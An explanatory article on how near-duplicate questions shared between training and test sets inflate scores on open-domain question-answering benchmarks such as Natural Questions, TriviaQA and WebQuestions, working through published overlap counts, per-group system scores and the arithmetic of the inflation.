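# Near-duplicate questions in training and test sets, and how they inflate question-answering scores

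## What a question-answering benchmark measures and how repeated questions get in

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare computer systems. They run each system on the questions and publish the percentage it answers correctly. Most readers take that percentage to show how well the system answers questions that are new to it.

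Some test questions are near-duplicates of training questions, with the same answer and often only one or two words changed. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) gives an example from Natural Questions, a benchmark that Google researchers built from search queries. Its test questions include "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training questions include "who does max voice in a goofy movie". A system can answer the first by repeating the answer it memorized for the second. Lewis and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the test questions in three widely used benchmarks are near-duplicates of this kind.

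### Training sets and test sets

To build and score a question-answering system, researchers collect questions with known answers, train the system on one part of the collection (the training set) and hold back another part to score it on (the test set). Many also keep a third part, the development set, for choosing settings. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, "anything goes" on the training set, and only the test set counts for ranking.

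Holding back test questions matters because a system can do very well on the questions it trained on and poorly on others. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and a simple statistical classifier, which scored 91.7 out of 100 on its training questions and 51.0 on the development questions. Only the development score is evidence of how well the classifier would answer new questions.

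*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains when that inference is sound. A test score is a system's average over the questions in the test set, and it is used to estimate the average the system would reach on unlimited fresh questions from the same source. The estimate is good if the test data are independent of the system (so nobody may train on them), the test items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The number of questions is rarely the problem here. The version of Natural Questions that Lewis and colleagues studied has 3,610 test questions, so the standard error is about 0.8 of a percentage point for a system that gets 45% of them right.

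Near-duplicates can make a score misleading without breaking any of these conditions. Suppose a large pool of questions naturally contains the same question in several wordings, and researchers split the pool at random. The test set is then a fair sample of the pool, repeats included, and the score is a reasonable estimate of how the system would do on the next question from that pool. The trouble starts when people publish that score and read it as an estimate of how the system would do on a question with no counterpart in training.

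Researchers mostly want a benchmark to show whether a new method of finding or storing facts works, and recall of the training answers has little bearing on that. One could still defend the ordinary score because real users repeat each other's questions, so a system that recalls answers to popular ones is of some use to them. Debbie Weinstein, a Google executive, told a marketing conference in Hamburg that 15% of each day's Google searches are new, which means somebody has made the other 85% before. Lewis and colleagues also count such recall as a competence, though the most basic one. But the largest training sets in their study hold about 79,000 questions, a tiny sample of what people ask.

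### Two tasks and two kinds of system

In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage along with the question. To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked them to write questions about each. One paragraph describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Every answer in SQuAD is, like this one, a stretch of text from the paragraph.

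In open-domain question answering, the system must answer without being given a passage. A typical question is "What U.S. state's motto is 'Live free or Die'?" (New Hampshire), which Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, take from an older set of evaluations. They also tested a system on SQuAD's questions without the paragraphs. This is much harder, because the system has to search some five million Wikipedia articles for the answer. Their search component returned five articles per question, and the answer appeared in at least one of them for 77.8% of the SQuAD questions. For the rest, the component that reads the articles could not find the answer.

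Chen and colleagues' system is open-book, meaning that it looks up documents before it answers. To answer how many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933, it searches Wikipedia and then reads what it has found. A closed-book system has no documents to consult, so it must answer from what the model stored during training. The exam analogy comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020). Their paper, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, uses T5, a language model trained to fill in words deleted from ordinary text. One of the paper's examples is a sentence stating that Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882. When later asked when Roosevelt was born, the model has to produce the date without any text to consult.

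Before testing T5, Roberts and colleagues trained it further on each benchmark's own training questions, which is standard practice. A closed-book system may therefore have learned an answer from the general text it was trained on first or from the benchmark's training questions and answers. Open-book systems are usually trained on the same questions and answers. When a test question repeats a training question, a correct answer counts the same however the system got it.

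### Exact match and F1

Exact match is the stricter of the two usual ways of scoring an answer. The scoring program lower-cases the system's answer and the reference answers and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It then gives full credit if the system's answer is identical to any reference, and no credit otherwise.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which two people answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Take the second as the reference. After clean-up it has four words and the shorter answer has two, both of which occur in the reference. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, is 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

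F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67,

where exact match gives 0. If there are several references the program keeps the best F1, and then it averages over all questions. The choice of measure makes a visible difference even for people: when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others, they got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

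Exact match especially underestimates systems that write their own answers instead of copying them from a document. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that had been automatically marked wrong and agreed with only 62% of those judgments. In 20 cases the model had phrased a right answer differently, in another 20 the list of accepted answers was incomplete (for a question about where the US launches space shuttles from, it contained only "florida"), and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. After correcting for these cases, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with automatic scores in the mid-thirties on the same benchmark.

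Scoring answers by their wording probably makes repeated questions look even easier. A system that has seen a near-duplicate can reproduce both the fact and the form the annotators used, such as "florida" rather than "Kennedy Space Center". On a new question, it has to guess which form they preferred.

### How near-duplicates get in

Questions can repeat across training and test sets without anyone cheating. The people who built these benchmarks took sensible steps, and repeats still got through.

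*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used only queries of eight words or more that several users had sent to Google within a short period. This rule favours questions that many people are asking at the time. People who want the same fact rarely type the same eight words, so the same question can enter the dataset in different wordings. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has a similar problem, because it gathered questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites whose writers draw on much the same facts. For example, two writers asked in which Bond film Jane Seymour played Solitaire. The main collection has 95,956 question-answer pairs but only 40,478 different answers. Questions with the same answer can still be different questions, but with so many shared answers, many could be repeats.

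WebQuestions, the third benchmark in the study by Lewis and colleagues, began as a crawl of Google Suggest, which proposes ways to complete a query. *Information Extraction over Structured Data*, an early paper to use the benchmark, describes the questions as "commonly asked questions". They include "what type of art did leonardo da vinci make?" and "what kind of art did leonardo da vinci produce?", one in the test set and the other in the training set.

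The builders then removed exact copies. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that every question in their collection is unique under exact string match, and Lewis and colleagues found no exact duplicates in any of the three benchmarks. But exact string matching misses two questions that differ by a single word, such as "type" in one and "kind" in the other.

The last step is to split the collection randomly into training and test sets. If the training set takes 80% of the collection, which is about its share in TriviaQA, and a test question has one rewording elsewhere in the collection, there is an 80% chance that the rewording is in the training set. With k rewordings, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2^k, which is 96% for two and over 99% for three. Random splitting is very poor at keeping related questions apart for the same reason that it is good at making the two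 sets resemble each other.

Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD's 536 articles at random, rather than its questions, so all questions about one article end up in the same set. Each of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' questions comes with a Wikipedia page, so they could have split by page, which would probably have kept many rewordings together. They split by question instead, and 79% of the pages in their development set also appear in the training set.

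The same thing happens outside question answering. *Refnd* (2026), a paper on leakage in datasets of related items, examines models that predict how strongly short proteins act against microbes. Under a random split, a small neural network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.664 with the measured values. In a representative split, 1,494 test proteins had a close relative in the training set and 231 did not. The correlation was 0.498 on the 231 without a close relative.

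### The size of the inflation

For question answering the effect on the score is simple to write down. Let p be the share of test questions that are repeated, R the system's score on those questions, and U its score on all the others. The published total is the weighted average

S = pR + (1 − p)U.

If U is the figure that a reader cares about, the published score overstates it by

S − U = pR + (1 − p)U − U = p(R − U).

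A hypothetical system with p = 0.3, R = 80 and U = 30 has a total score of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45, of which 0.3 × (80 − 30) = 15 points are inflation. A reader who sees 45 expects the system to get nearly half of all new questions right, but it gets fewer than a third. A system that scores 45 on both repeated and new questions would have the same total, so telling the two systems apart requires marking which test questions are repeats.

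It would be too quick to put all 15 points down to memory. Questions that many people ask tend to concern well-known facts, which many documents state, and a system might find them easier even if it had never seen a rewording. Write R₀ for the score the system would have reached on the repeated questions had their near-duplicates been missing from its training set. Then

R − U = (R − R₀) + (R₀ − U),

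and only the first bracket is due to memory. If R₀ were 50 in the invented case, memory would account for 9 of the 15 points and the easiness of the questions for the other 6.

The clean way to find R₀ is to train the system twice, once with the repeats and once without, and score both versions on the same questions. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) does this for programs that classify rows in tables of data, pairing each contaminated run with a clean run on the same split. Duplicated test items did the most damage with random forests, which combine many decision trees, while a different kind of leak did more damage with other methods. So although p may be a property of the benchmark, R − U is likely to vary between systems on the same questions. Lewis and colleagues had no such pairs. They relied largely on the finished predictions of published systems and compared scores on different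 groups of questions, which gives R − U but not R₀.

The important questions are how large p and R − U are on widely used benchmarks, and how much of R − U comes from memory. Even p is hard to determine for language models trained on huge web crawls because, as the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, the people running the test do not know what was in the training data.

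## Counting repeated questions in three open-domain benchmarks

Calculating how much repeats inflate a score requires p, the share of test questions that have a near-duplicate in the training set. Lewis and colleagues estimated p at roughly a third for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and a little over a quarter for WebQuestions. Annotators judged whether two questions were the same, so these estimates depend on which pairs they saw and how strict they were.

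### The three benchmarks

Natural Questions was originally a reading task. Each question came with a Wikipedia page, and the system had to find the answer on that page or report that there was none. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) turned it into an open-domain benchmark by discarding the pages and keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (roughly, words). Of the 307,373 original training questions, 87,925 passed this filter, and a random tenth of those became the new development set. Google had kept the original test set private, so Lee and colleagues tested on the original development set, which the filter reduced from 7,830 questions to 3,610.

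Unlike the people who typed these queries, the trivia writers behind TriviaQA already knew the answers. Lee and colleagues point out that such writers tend to put hints in their questions. One TriviaQA question about the name L. Frank Baum gave his Hollywood home includes the hint that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Two writers who ask for the same fact can choose different hints, so repeats in TriviaQA can look less alike than repeats in Natural Questions. Joshi and colleagues examined 200 of the TriviaQA answers and found that about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA also accepts any other name that Wikipedia lists for the same thing.

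Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, built WebQuestions with a crawl that was almost certain to collect variants of the same questions. Starting with "Where was Barack Obama born?", their program removed the name, the words before it, or the words after it, and used Google Suggest to complete the rest. Each request returned five questions, and the program repeated the process with those until it had visited a million. They then sent a random 100,000 to crowdworkers, who earned three cents per question and picked the answer from the relevant page of Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and things. At least two workers agreed on the answer to 6,642 questions. The finished benchmark has 5,810 questions, a random 35% of which form the test set.

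Lewis and colleagues report that the WebQuestions training set has 3,778 questions. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) lists 361 of these as development data. Lewis and colleagues used the same development split and left development data out of their counts, so they presumably searched the other 3,417.

All three benchmarks are random splits without exact duplicates. The table gives their sizes and the two kinds of overlap.

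| Benchmark | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions | Answer overlap | Question overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

### Overlapping answers

Answer overlap is the easier of the two to measure because a program can check the whole test set. The program cleans up every reference answer the same way exact-match scoring does. It then counts a test question as having answer overlap if at least one of its reference answers is identical to a reference answer of any training question.

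In a small random sample from the three test sets, the answers that also occur in training include "David Bowie", "India", "Zeus", "2011" and "8". Answers that don't occur in training include "Cloves", "ice-cream sundae" and "1,020 – 1,080 kg". Two unrelated questions can both have the answer "2011", so answer overlap alone is weak evidence of repeated questions. But it does measure how often a system could be right by picking from the answers in its training data.

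TriviaQA has the highest answer overlap, but this does not show that its questions cover the same facts more often. It averages 13.7 reference answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions and 2.4 in WebQuestions, and Lewis and colleagues say they would expect more overlap for that reason. Each additional reference is another chance of a match. With few references, differences in wording can prevent a match. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, and got 11 different correct short answers, including "to the lungs" and "lungs". The clean-up removes the article from the first, but "to lungs" is still not identical to "lungs". Two questions in Natural Questions can therefore have the same answer without being counted as a match. TriviaQA's long lists of alternative names prevent most such misses,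 though they probably also produce some accidental matches between different people or places with the same nickname.

In WebQuestions, 57.9% of the test questions have an answer that occurs in the training set. This is lower than in the other two benchmarks but in a way more striking, because the WebQuestions training set is about a twenty-third the size of the one in Natural Questions.

### Overlapping questions

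Lewis and colleagues had people look for repeated questions in a random sample of 1,000 test questions from each benchmark. They argue that hand-written rules or a paraphrase classifier would miss some real repeats and flag some false ones.

Comparing each test question with 79,000 training questions by hand would take too long, so a program first listed candidates. A training question qualified if it shared a reference answer with the test question, or if a reference answer of one contained a reference answer of the other, as "to the lungs" contains "lungs". If more than 50 training questions qualified, the program kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. If none qualified, the test question counted as not repeated and no annotator checked it. Three expert annotators then marked each listed training question that was a paraphrase of the test question and had the same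 answer.

Two annotators labelled each of 100 examples, so that their judgments could serve as a check on each other, and they agreed on 93%. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who never read the questions would also agree fairly often if both usually chose "not repeated". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lewis and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85. With an observed agreement of 0.93, that implies a chance agreement of about 0.53, since (0.93 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.85. Two people would reach 0.53 if each randomly marked about 37% of the examples as repeated. The annotators' agreement was about 85% of the way from chance to perfect, which is good for a task like this. However, kappa only measures whether they applied the same standard,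 so two annotators who are both too lenient can still agree perfectly.

The annotators found a near-duplicate for 325 of the 1,000 questions sampled from Natural Questions, 336 of the 1,000 from TriviaQA and 275 of the 1,000 from WebQuestions. The standard error at this sample size is about 1.5 percentage points, so by the annotators' standard the true share for Natural Questions is probably between 30 and 35%. The difference between Natural Questions and TriviaQA could easily be sampling error.

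In all three benchmarks, question overlap is close to half of answer overlap. So about half of the test questions whose answers appear in the training set also appear there themselves, and the rest are new.

On average, a repeated test question in Natural Questions has 2.8 near-duplicates in the training set. Cleaning up the benchmark by deleting only the closest training match would therefore often leave another near-duplicate in place.

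### How similar the pairs are

Lewis and colleagues also sorted 100 of the repeated pairs by how much understanding a system would need to match them. In 81, the two questions differed by only one or two words. Another 14 required some ability to recognize paraphrases, and 5 required more than that.

Some repeated questions are easy to detect. For example, the test set has "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set has "who played pink in the movie the wall". The answer to both is Bob Geldof. Most of the words are the same and in the same order, so a program could match the two questions by comparing the words alone.

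The question "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" is harder to match with its training counterpart, "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru". A system has to connect leading a conquest with being a conquistador and treat Peru and South America as interchangeable here. The answer to both is Francisco Pizarro. A TriviaQA pair about the 1707 naval disaster off the Scilly Isles is similarly difficult. One question asks for the British admiral who died when four of his ships sank, and the other asks who commanded the fleet.

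The hardest example in the paper also comes from trivia. The test question asks on which North Sea island both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived. The training question asks on which English island Aidan founded a monastery in 653, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name. The answer to both is Lindisfarne, but apart from Aidan the two questions share almost no clues. A system that learns the answer from the training question and gives it for the test question has arguably done more than memorize. Only about one in twenty pairs are like this, so they have little effect on the overall result.

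### Repeats that the count misses

Lewis and colleagues call their figure a tight lower bound on question overlap. Annotators could only mark repeats on the lists they were given, so they missed any near-duplicate that the program failed to list. For example, a popular answer such as "2011" may belong to more than 50 training questions. Paraphrases that share few words with the test question are then the most likely to fall outside the listed top 50.

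The program also misses repeats whose stored answers do not resemble each other. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found such a pair while annotating the same three benchmarks for *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*. Both questions ask where Dolly Parton grew up, but the stored answer is "Tennessee" for one and "Sevierville", a town in Tennessee, for the other. Whether this pair should count is debatable. The question is the same, but a system would get no credit for repeating a memorized training answer, so the pair does not inflate the score.

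Leaving out the development sets lowers the count as well. Lewis and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know what systems could have memorized in training. But one system they scored, a large T5 model, had also trained on the development questions, so its true overlap is somewhat higher than the table shows. The difference cannot be very large. In Natural Questions, the development and training sets come from the same pool, and the development set is a random tenth of it. If a test question is reworded somewhere in that pool, there is at least a 90% chance that a rewording is in the training set. Adding the development questions should therefore raise the figure from 32.5% to at most about 36% (32.5 / 0.9).

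### Pairs that may not be repeats

A lower bound holds only if every pair the annotators accepted is a real repeat, and some of the examples in the paper's appendix are doubtful. One WebQuestions pair matches "where was bin laden found and killed?" with "what country was osama bin laden killed in?". The answer given for the pair is Abbottabad, which is a city, but the second question asks for a country. Another pair matches a question about the last time the New York Mets won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant. The pennant is the league title, and the Mets have won it in years when they lost the World Series. A third pair matches a question about the musical period in which Beethoven lived with one about the music he composed.

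These are three of the twelve WebQuestions pairs in the appendix. If a quarter of WebQuestions repeats were spurious, the question overlap would fall from 27.5% to about 21%. But the paper does not explain how the twelve were chosen, so this is only an indication of how much the doubtful cases could matter. The twelve TriviaQA pairs look sound. Only one of the twelve Natural Questions pairs seems questionable. It equates enforcing the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms with having the final say on its meaning.

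WebQuestions' method of collecting answers is probably part of the problem. Crowdworkers could choose only from what was on the Freebase page, and Berant and colleagues admit that some of the answers are only roughly accurate. Asked what James Madison was most famous for, the workers chose "President of the United States" and not his authorship of the Bill of Rights. With such rough answers, two different questions about the same subject can easily share an answer. The annotators, who were looking for pairs with the same answer, may then have accepted such pairs too readily.

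The bin Laden pair is a poor example of a repeated question, but including it is less of a mistake than it looks when interpreting a score. A system that learned to answer "Abbottabad" to the training question could give the same answer to the test question from memory and get credit for it.

### A stricter recount

Liu and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 2020 study, later counted again using a narrower definition of a repeated question. Their program selected a pair only if the answers matched or one contained the other, the wording was similar enough, and both questions named the same Wikipedia entities. Four expert annotators then checked these pairs and accepted only superficial rewordings. They rejected "Who played Mark on the show The Rifleman?" as a repeat of "Who played the boy on the show The Rifleman?" because matching the two requires knowing that Mark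 is the boy.

By this standard, the repeated test questions number 837 of 3,610 in Natural Questions (23.2%), 458 of a random sample of 2,000 in TriviaQA (22.9%), and 501 of 2,032 in WebQuestions (24.7%). The Natural Questions and TriviaQA rates are about ten percentage points lower than in the first count.

Whether p for Natural Questions is nearer 23% or 33% seems to depend mainly on whether one counts rewordings that take some understanding to recognize. If 81% of the repeats in Natural Questions differ by only one or two words, as in the sample of 100 pairs, these easy repeats make up about 26% of the test set (0.81 × 32.5), close to 23%. Liu and colleagues also left about 30% of the Natural Questions test set out of all their categories, and those questions may include more repeats.

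## How seven systems scored on repeated and unseen questions

Repeats inflate a score by p(R − U). On Natural Questions, the share of repeats, p, is between a quarter and a third. The other factor, R − U, is how much better a system scores on repeated questions than on the others. Lewis and colleagues measured this for seven systems by dividing the test questions into three groups and scoring each group separately.

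### Three groups of questions

A system can answer a repeated question by storing the training questions with their answers and recognizing which question has come up again. Lewis and colleagues call this question memorization.

A new question with a known answer has no near-duplicate in training, but its answer is also the answer to a different training question. A system could do well on these questions by picking the most suitable answer from the fixed list of training answers, so Lewis and colleagues call this ability answer classification. They excluded repeated questions from this group because those are much easier and would have raised its score.

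Such a list is useless for a no-overlap question because the right answer is not on it. The system has to find the answer in a document or recall it from the general text it trained on. Lewis and colleagues call this QA generalization and consider it the hardest of the three.

In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions repeat a training question, and 63.6% have an answer that appears in the training set. Another 31.1% are therefore new questions with a known answer, and the remaining 36.4% have no overlap.

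The groups also differ in how common their answers are. Countries, whole numbers and public figures are common answers that tend to appear in training, so Lewis and colleagues expect fewer of them among the no-overlap questions. A system that does well on popular subjects and poorly on obscure ones would score lower on those questions for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues later studied what makes unseen questions hard.

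### The seven systems

Three of the systems are open-book, two are closed-book, and two are simple baselines that can only repeat training answers.

- DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), built by Karpukhin and colleagues, turns questions and Wikipedia passages into lists of numbers called embeddings. It retrieves the passages whose embeddings best match the question's and copies an answer out of them.
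- RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation) also retrieves passages by their embeddings, but it writes the answer itself, using a language model called BART.
- FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) retrieves 100 passages and writes its answer with all of them in view. It was the best system at the time.
- T5-11B is a closed-book system from Roberts and colleagues, with about 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had extra practice at filling in deleted names and dates.
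- BART also appears on its own as a closed-book system, with about 406 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues trained it themselves to answer questions without documents.
- The dense nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training question whose DPR embedding is closest to that of the test question, and returns its answer.
- The TF-IDF nearest-neighbour baseline does the same by comparing words, with rare words counting for more. It needs no training at all.

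### Scores on Natural Questions

The scores below are percentages of exact matches.

| System | All test questions | Repeated | New question, known answer | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Dense nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
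| TF-IDF nearest neighbour | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

FiD answers half of all test questions correctly but only about a third of the no-overlap questions, so its total overstates how well it answers new ones. Scores drop far more steeply for the closed-book systems. One of them, T5-11B, has the highest score of any system on repeated questions but answers fewer than one in ten no-overlap questions correctly.

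Only 325 of the 1,000 annotated questions are repeats, so a score of about 70% on that group has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 325) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. FiD's true score on repeated questions could easily be anywhere from 66 to 76. FiD, RAG, DPR, BART and the dense baseline all score between 67 and 72 there, and these data cannot rank them. T5-11B's lead of six points over FiD is suggestive but not conclusive. The differences on no-overlap questions are another matter, since FiD leads RAG by almost ten points and DPR by fifteen.

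RAG and BART write answers with the same language model, but only RAG gives it documents to read, so comparing them shows how much the documents help. They raise the score on repeated questions by only about 3 points, from 67.6 to 70.7. The gain is about 25 points on new questions with a known answer and 24 on no-overlap questions. On a benchmark made up only of repeated questions, looking things up would seem barely worthwhile.

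Lewis and colleagues describe BART as incapable of producing answers it had not seen in training. This is nearly right, since its score of 0.8% on questions with such answers amounts to about three correct out of 364. But the score only shows that BART is almost never correct on these questions, and it could be producing new answers that are wrong. T5-11B gets about 34 of the 364 right, so not all closed-book systems fail this way. T5-11B has about 27 times as many parameters as BART and also had the extra practice with names and dates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of practice.

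### A baseline that only repeats training answers

The dense nearest-neighbour baseline, which never composes an answer, clearly beats BART on TriviaQA, by 28.9 to 26.7. The two tie on Natural Questions, where the baseline scores 26.7 and BART 26.5, a difference of about seven questions out of 3,610. BART leads on WebQuestions by 27.4 to 26.4, and it beats the TF-IDF baseline on all three datasets. These results only partly support the statement in Lewis and colleagues' abstract that simple nearest-neighbour models outperform BART.

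Even a tie reflects poorly on BART, a large neural network that needed a good deal of training to do about as well as a program that looks up the most similar training question. The TF-IDF baseline, which only compares the words in questions, still gets 22% of Natural Questions right. Any system's total score on this benchmark should be judged against that figure.

The dense baseline also correctly answers 7.0% of the new questions with a known answer, and 17.1% of such questions on WebQuestions. The annotators judged that none of these questions has a near-duplicate in the training set. In some cases, the closest training question probably happened to have the same answer. In others, the annotators may have missed a repeat or applied a stricter standard than the scoring program does.

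*PAQ* (2021) later built a system on the same idea, with a bank of 65 million automatically generated questions and their answers and a program, RePAQ, that searches the bank for a match. When RePAQ was right, the question it had found was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time, and 9% of the test questions were in the bank word for word. RePAQ is useful if the bank covers what people ask, but a correct answer mostly shows that the bank contained the question.

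### TriviaQA and WebQuestions

The same pattern appears on the other two benchmarks, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. On TriviaQA, FiD scores 67.6 overall, 87.5 on repeated questions and 42.8 on no-overlap questions; on the latter, BART again scores 0.8. The dense baseline beats DPR on repeated questions in both benchmarks, by 81.5 to 80.4 on TriviaQA and 78.8 to 74.1 on WebQuestions. RAG beats the baseline on these questions by only one or two points, and FiD beats the baseline by six on TriviaQA.

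The WebQuestions results suggest that closed-book systems can do more than repeat answers memorized from the training questions. T5-11B gets 22.0% of the no-overlap questions right, compared with 22.2% for DPR and 21.1% for RAG, both of which can consult Wikipedia. Many of the facts were presumably in the general text that T5-11B trained on first, because these are commonly asked questions about well-known subjects.

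On WebQuestions, RAG scores 3.1 points higher than DPR overall. It leads by 6.9 points on repeated questions and by 6.0 on new questions with a known answer, but trails by about a point on no-overlap questions. On this evidence, a researcher choosing a system for unfamiliar questions would have no reason to prefer RAG, despite its higher overall score.

Lewis and colleagues could not fill in every cell of their results table because FiD's developers had not used WebQuestions and T5-11B had been trained on a different split of TriviaQA.

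### How much of each total comes from repeats

The published scores and the sizes of the groups are enough to work out where a system's correct answers come from. For every 100 Natural Questions test questions, FiD gets

0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 ≈ 50.8

right. Repeated questions therefore supply 23.2 / 50.8, or about 46%, of its correct answers. On everything else it gets (15.0 + 12.6) / 0.675 ≈ 41% right. The next table applies the same arithmetic to all seven systems. These figures are calculations from the table of scores above and do not appear in the paper.

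| System | Published total | Correct answers that come from repeats | Score without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 46% | 41 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 54% | 29 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 56% | 26 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 71% | 15 |
| BART | 26.5 | 86% | 5 |
| Dense nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 91% | 3 |
| TF-IDF nearest neighbour | 22.2 | 94% | 2 |

Measured by p(R − U), repeats add about 10 points to FiD's score and about 20 to those of T5-11B and BART. Because the closed-book systems gain more, repeats make them look closer to the open-book systems than they are. T5-11B is less than 5 points behind DPR on the published totals but 11 points behind without repeats, and its distance from FiD grows from 15 points to about 26. The scores without repeats give much less support than the totals to the idea, reasonable in 2020, that a large enough model might soon do without documents.

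The weighted sums fall short of the published totals for all seven systems, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The totals cover all 3,610 test questions, while the repeated group comes from the 1,000 that annotators checked, and that sample may have contained slightly fewer repeats than the full set. A true share of repeats of 34 to 37% would close the gap for each system. Starting from the published totals instead would raise the scores without repeats by 1 to 2.5 points for the five trained systems, without changing their order.

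FiD would keep many of the correct answers counted in the 46% even if its training set had no near-duplicates, because it can look things up. One rough way to estimate the loss is to assume that, without near-duplicates, a system would do as well on the repeated questions as it does on new questions with a known answer. FiD's score on the repeated questions would then drop from 71.3 to 48.3, lowering its overall score by about 7.5 points. BART's overall score would drop by almost 19 points. These are probably overestimates, since the repeated questions are likely to be easier to begin with.

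### The average gap

The preprint's abstract gives a mean difference of 63 points between "repeated and non-repeated data". Lewis and colleagues changed this to 61 in the version published in 2021. Neither number follows exactly from the preprint's table, where repeated scores exceed no-overlap scores by a mean of 60 points across the 19 available combinations of system and benchmark, or 56 points without the two nearest-neighbour baselines.

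The abstract's figure probably includes the baselines. Lewis and colleagues also report an average drop of 45 points from repeated questions to new questions with a known answer, and the table yields that number only with the baselines included. Without them, the drop is 37 points. A nearest-neighbour baseline scores zero on no-overlap questions by construction, so its gap doesn't measure generalization. The 56-point gap is therefore a better summary of the five trained systems.

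The averages near 60 count only no-overlap questions as "non-repeated". They leave out the many new questions that have a known answer, on which systems do better. R − U compares repeated questions with all others, and its mean for the five trained systems is still about 47 points. With p near 0.3, repeats add roughly 14 points to a typical total.

### The same training questions in 2025 and 2026

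These systems date from 2020, and several others have since scored higher. On OpenCodePapers' *question answering on natural questions* leaderboard, FiD scores 51.4, EMDR² (2021) scores 52.5, and RankRAG (2024), which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, scores 54.2. The gain of 2.8 points in four years is small enough that an improvement of under nine points on repeated questions alone would produce it.

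Researchers still train on the same questions. Much of the recent work concerns search agents, language models that write search queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. *Search-R1* (2025) trains such an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on its final answer to each question. The training set combines the training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. The paper then tests the agent on seven benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

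This arrangement has become standard. *ReSeek* (2025) and *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) use it, and *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) gives its size as 169,615 training questions and 51,713 test questions. *CO-GRAFT* (November 2026) still trains on the same two sets and tests on 1,000 random questions from each. If the annotators' rate holds for this sample, about 325 of its 1,000 Natural Questions test questions have a near-duplicate in the training data.

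Lewis and colleagues won a best short paper award for their study, but papers on search agents trained this way have not adopted its three groups. None appears to report separate scores for repeated and unseen questions. Papers usually report one exact-match score per benchmark, and *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* pools all seven benchmarks into one weighted average. Some papers partly address the problem. *OpenRAG* (2025) marks the systems in its results table that had access to a benchmark's training questions, and *ReSeek* adds a test about an invented world, where old answers do not help.

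Separate scores would be useful because an agent can reach the same total in different ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes two versions of an agent with equal exact-match scores: one searches, while the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory.

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) did check for overlap, by comparing the 169,615 training questions with all 51,713 test questions. They counted two questions as similar if they shared an answer and had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6, meaning that at least 60% of the distinct words across the two questions appeared in both. They found a similar training question for 1,108 test questions (2.1%), and 14 exact matches.

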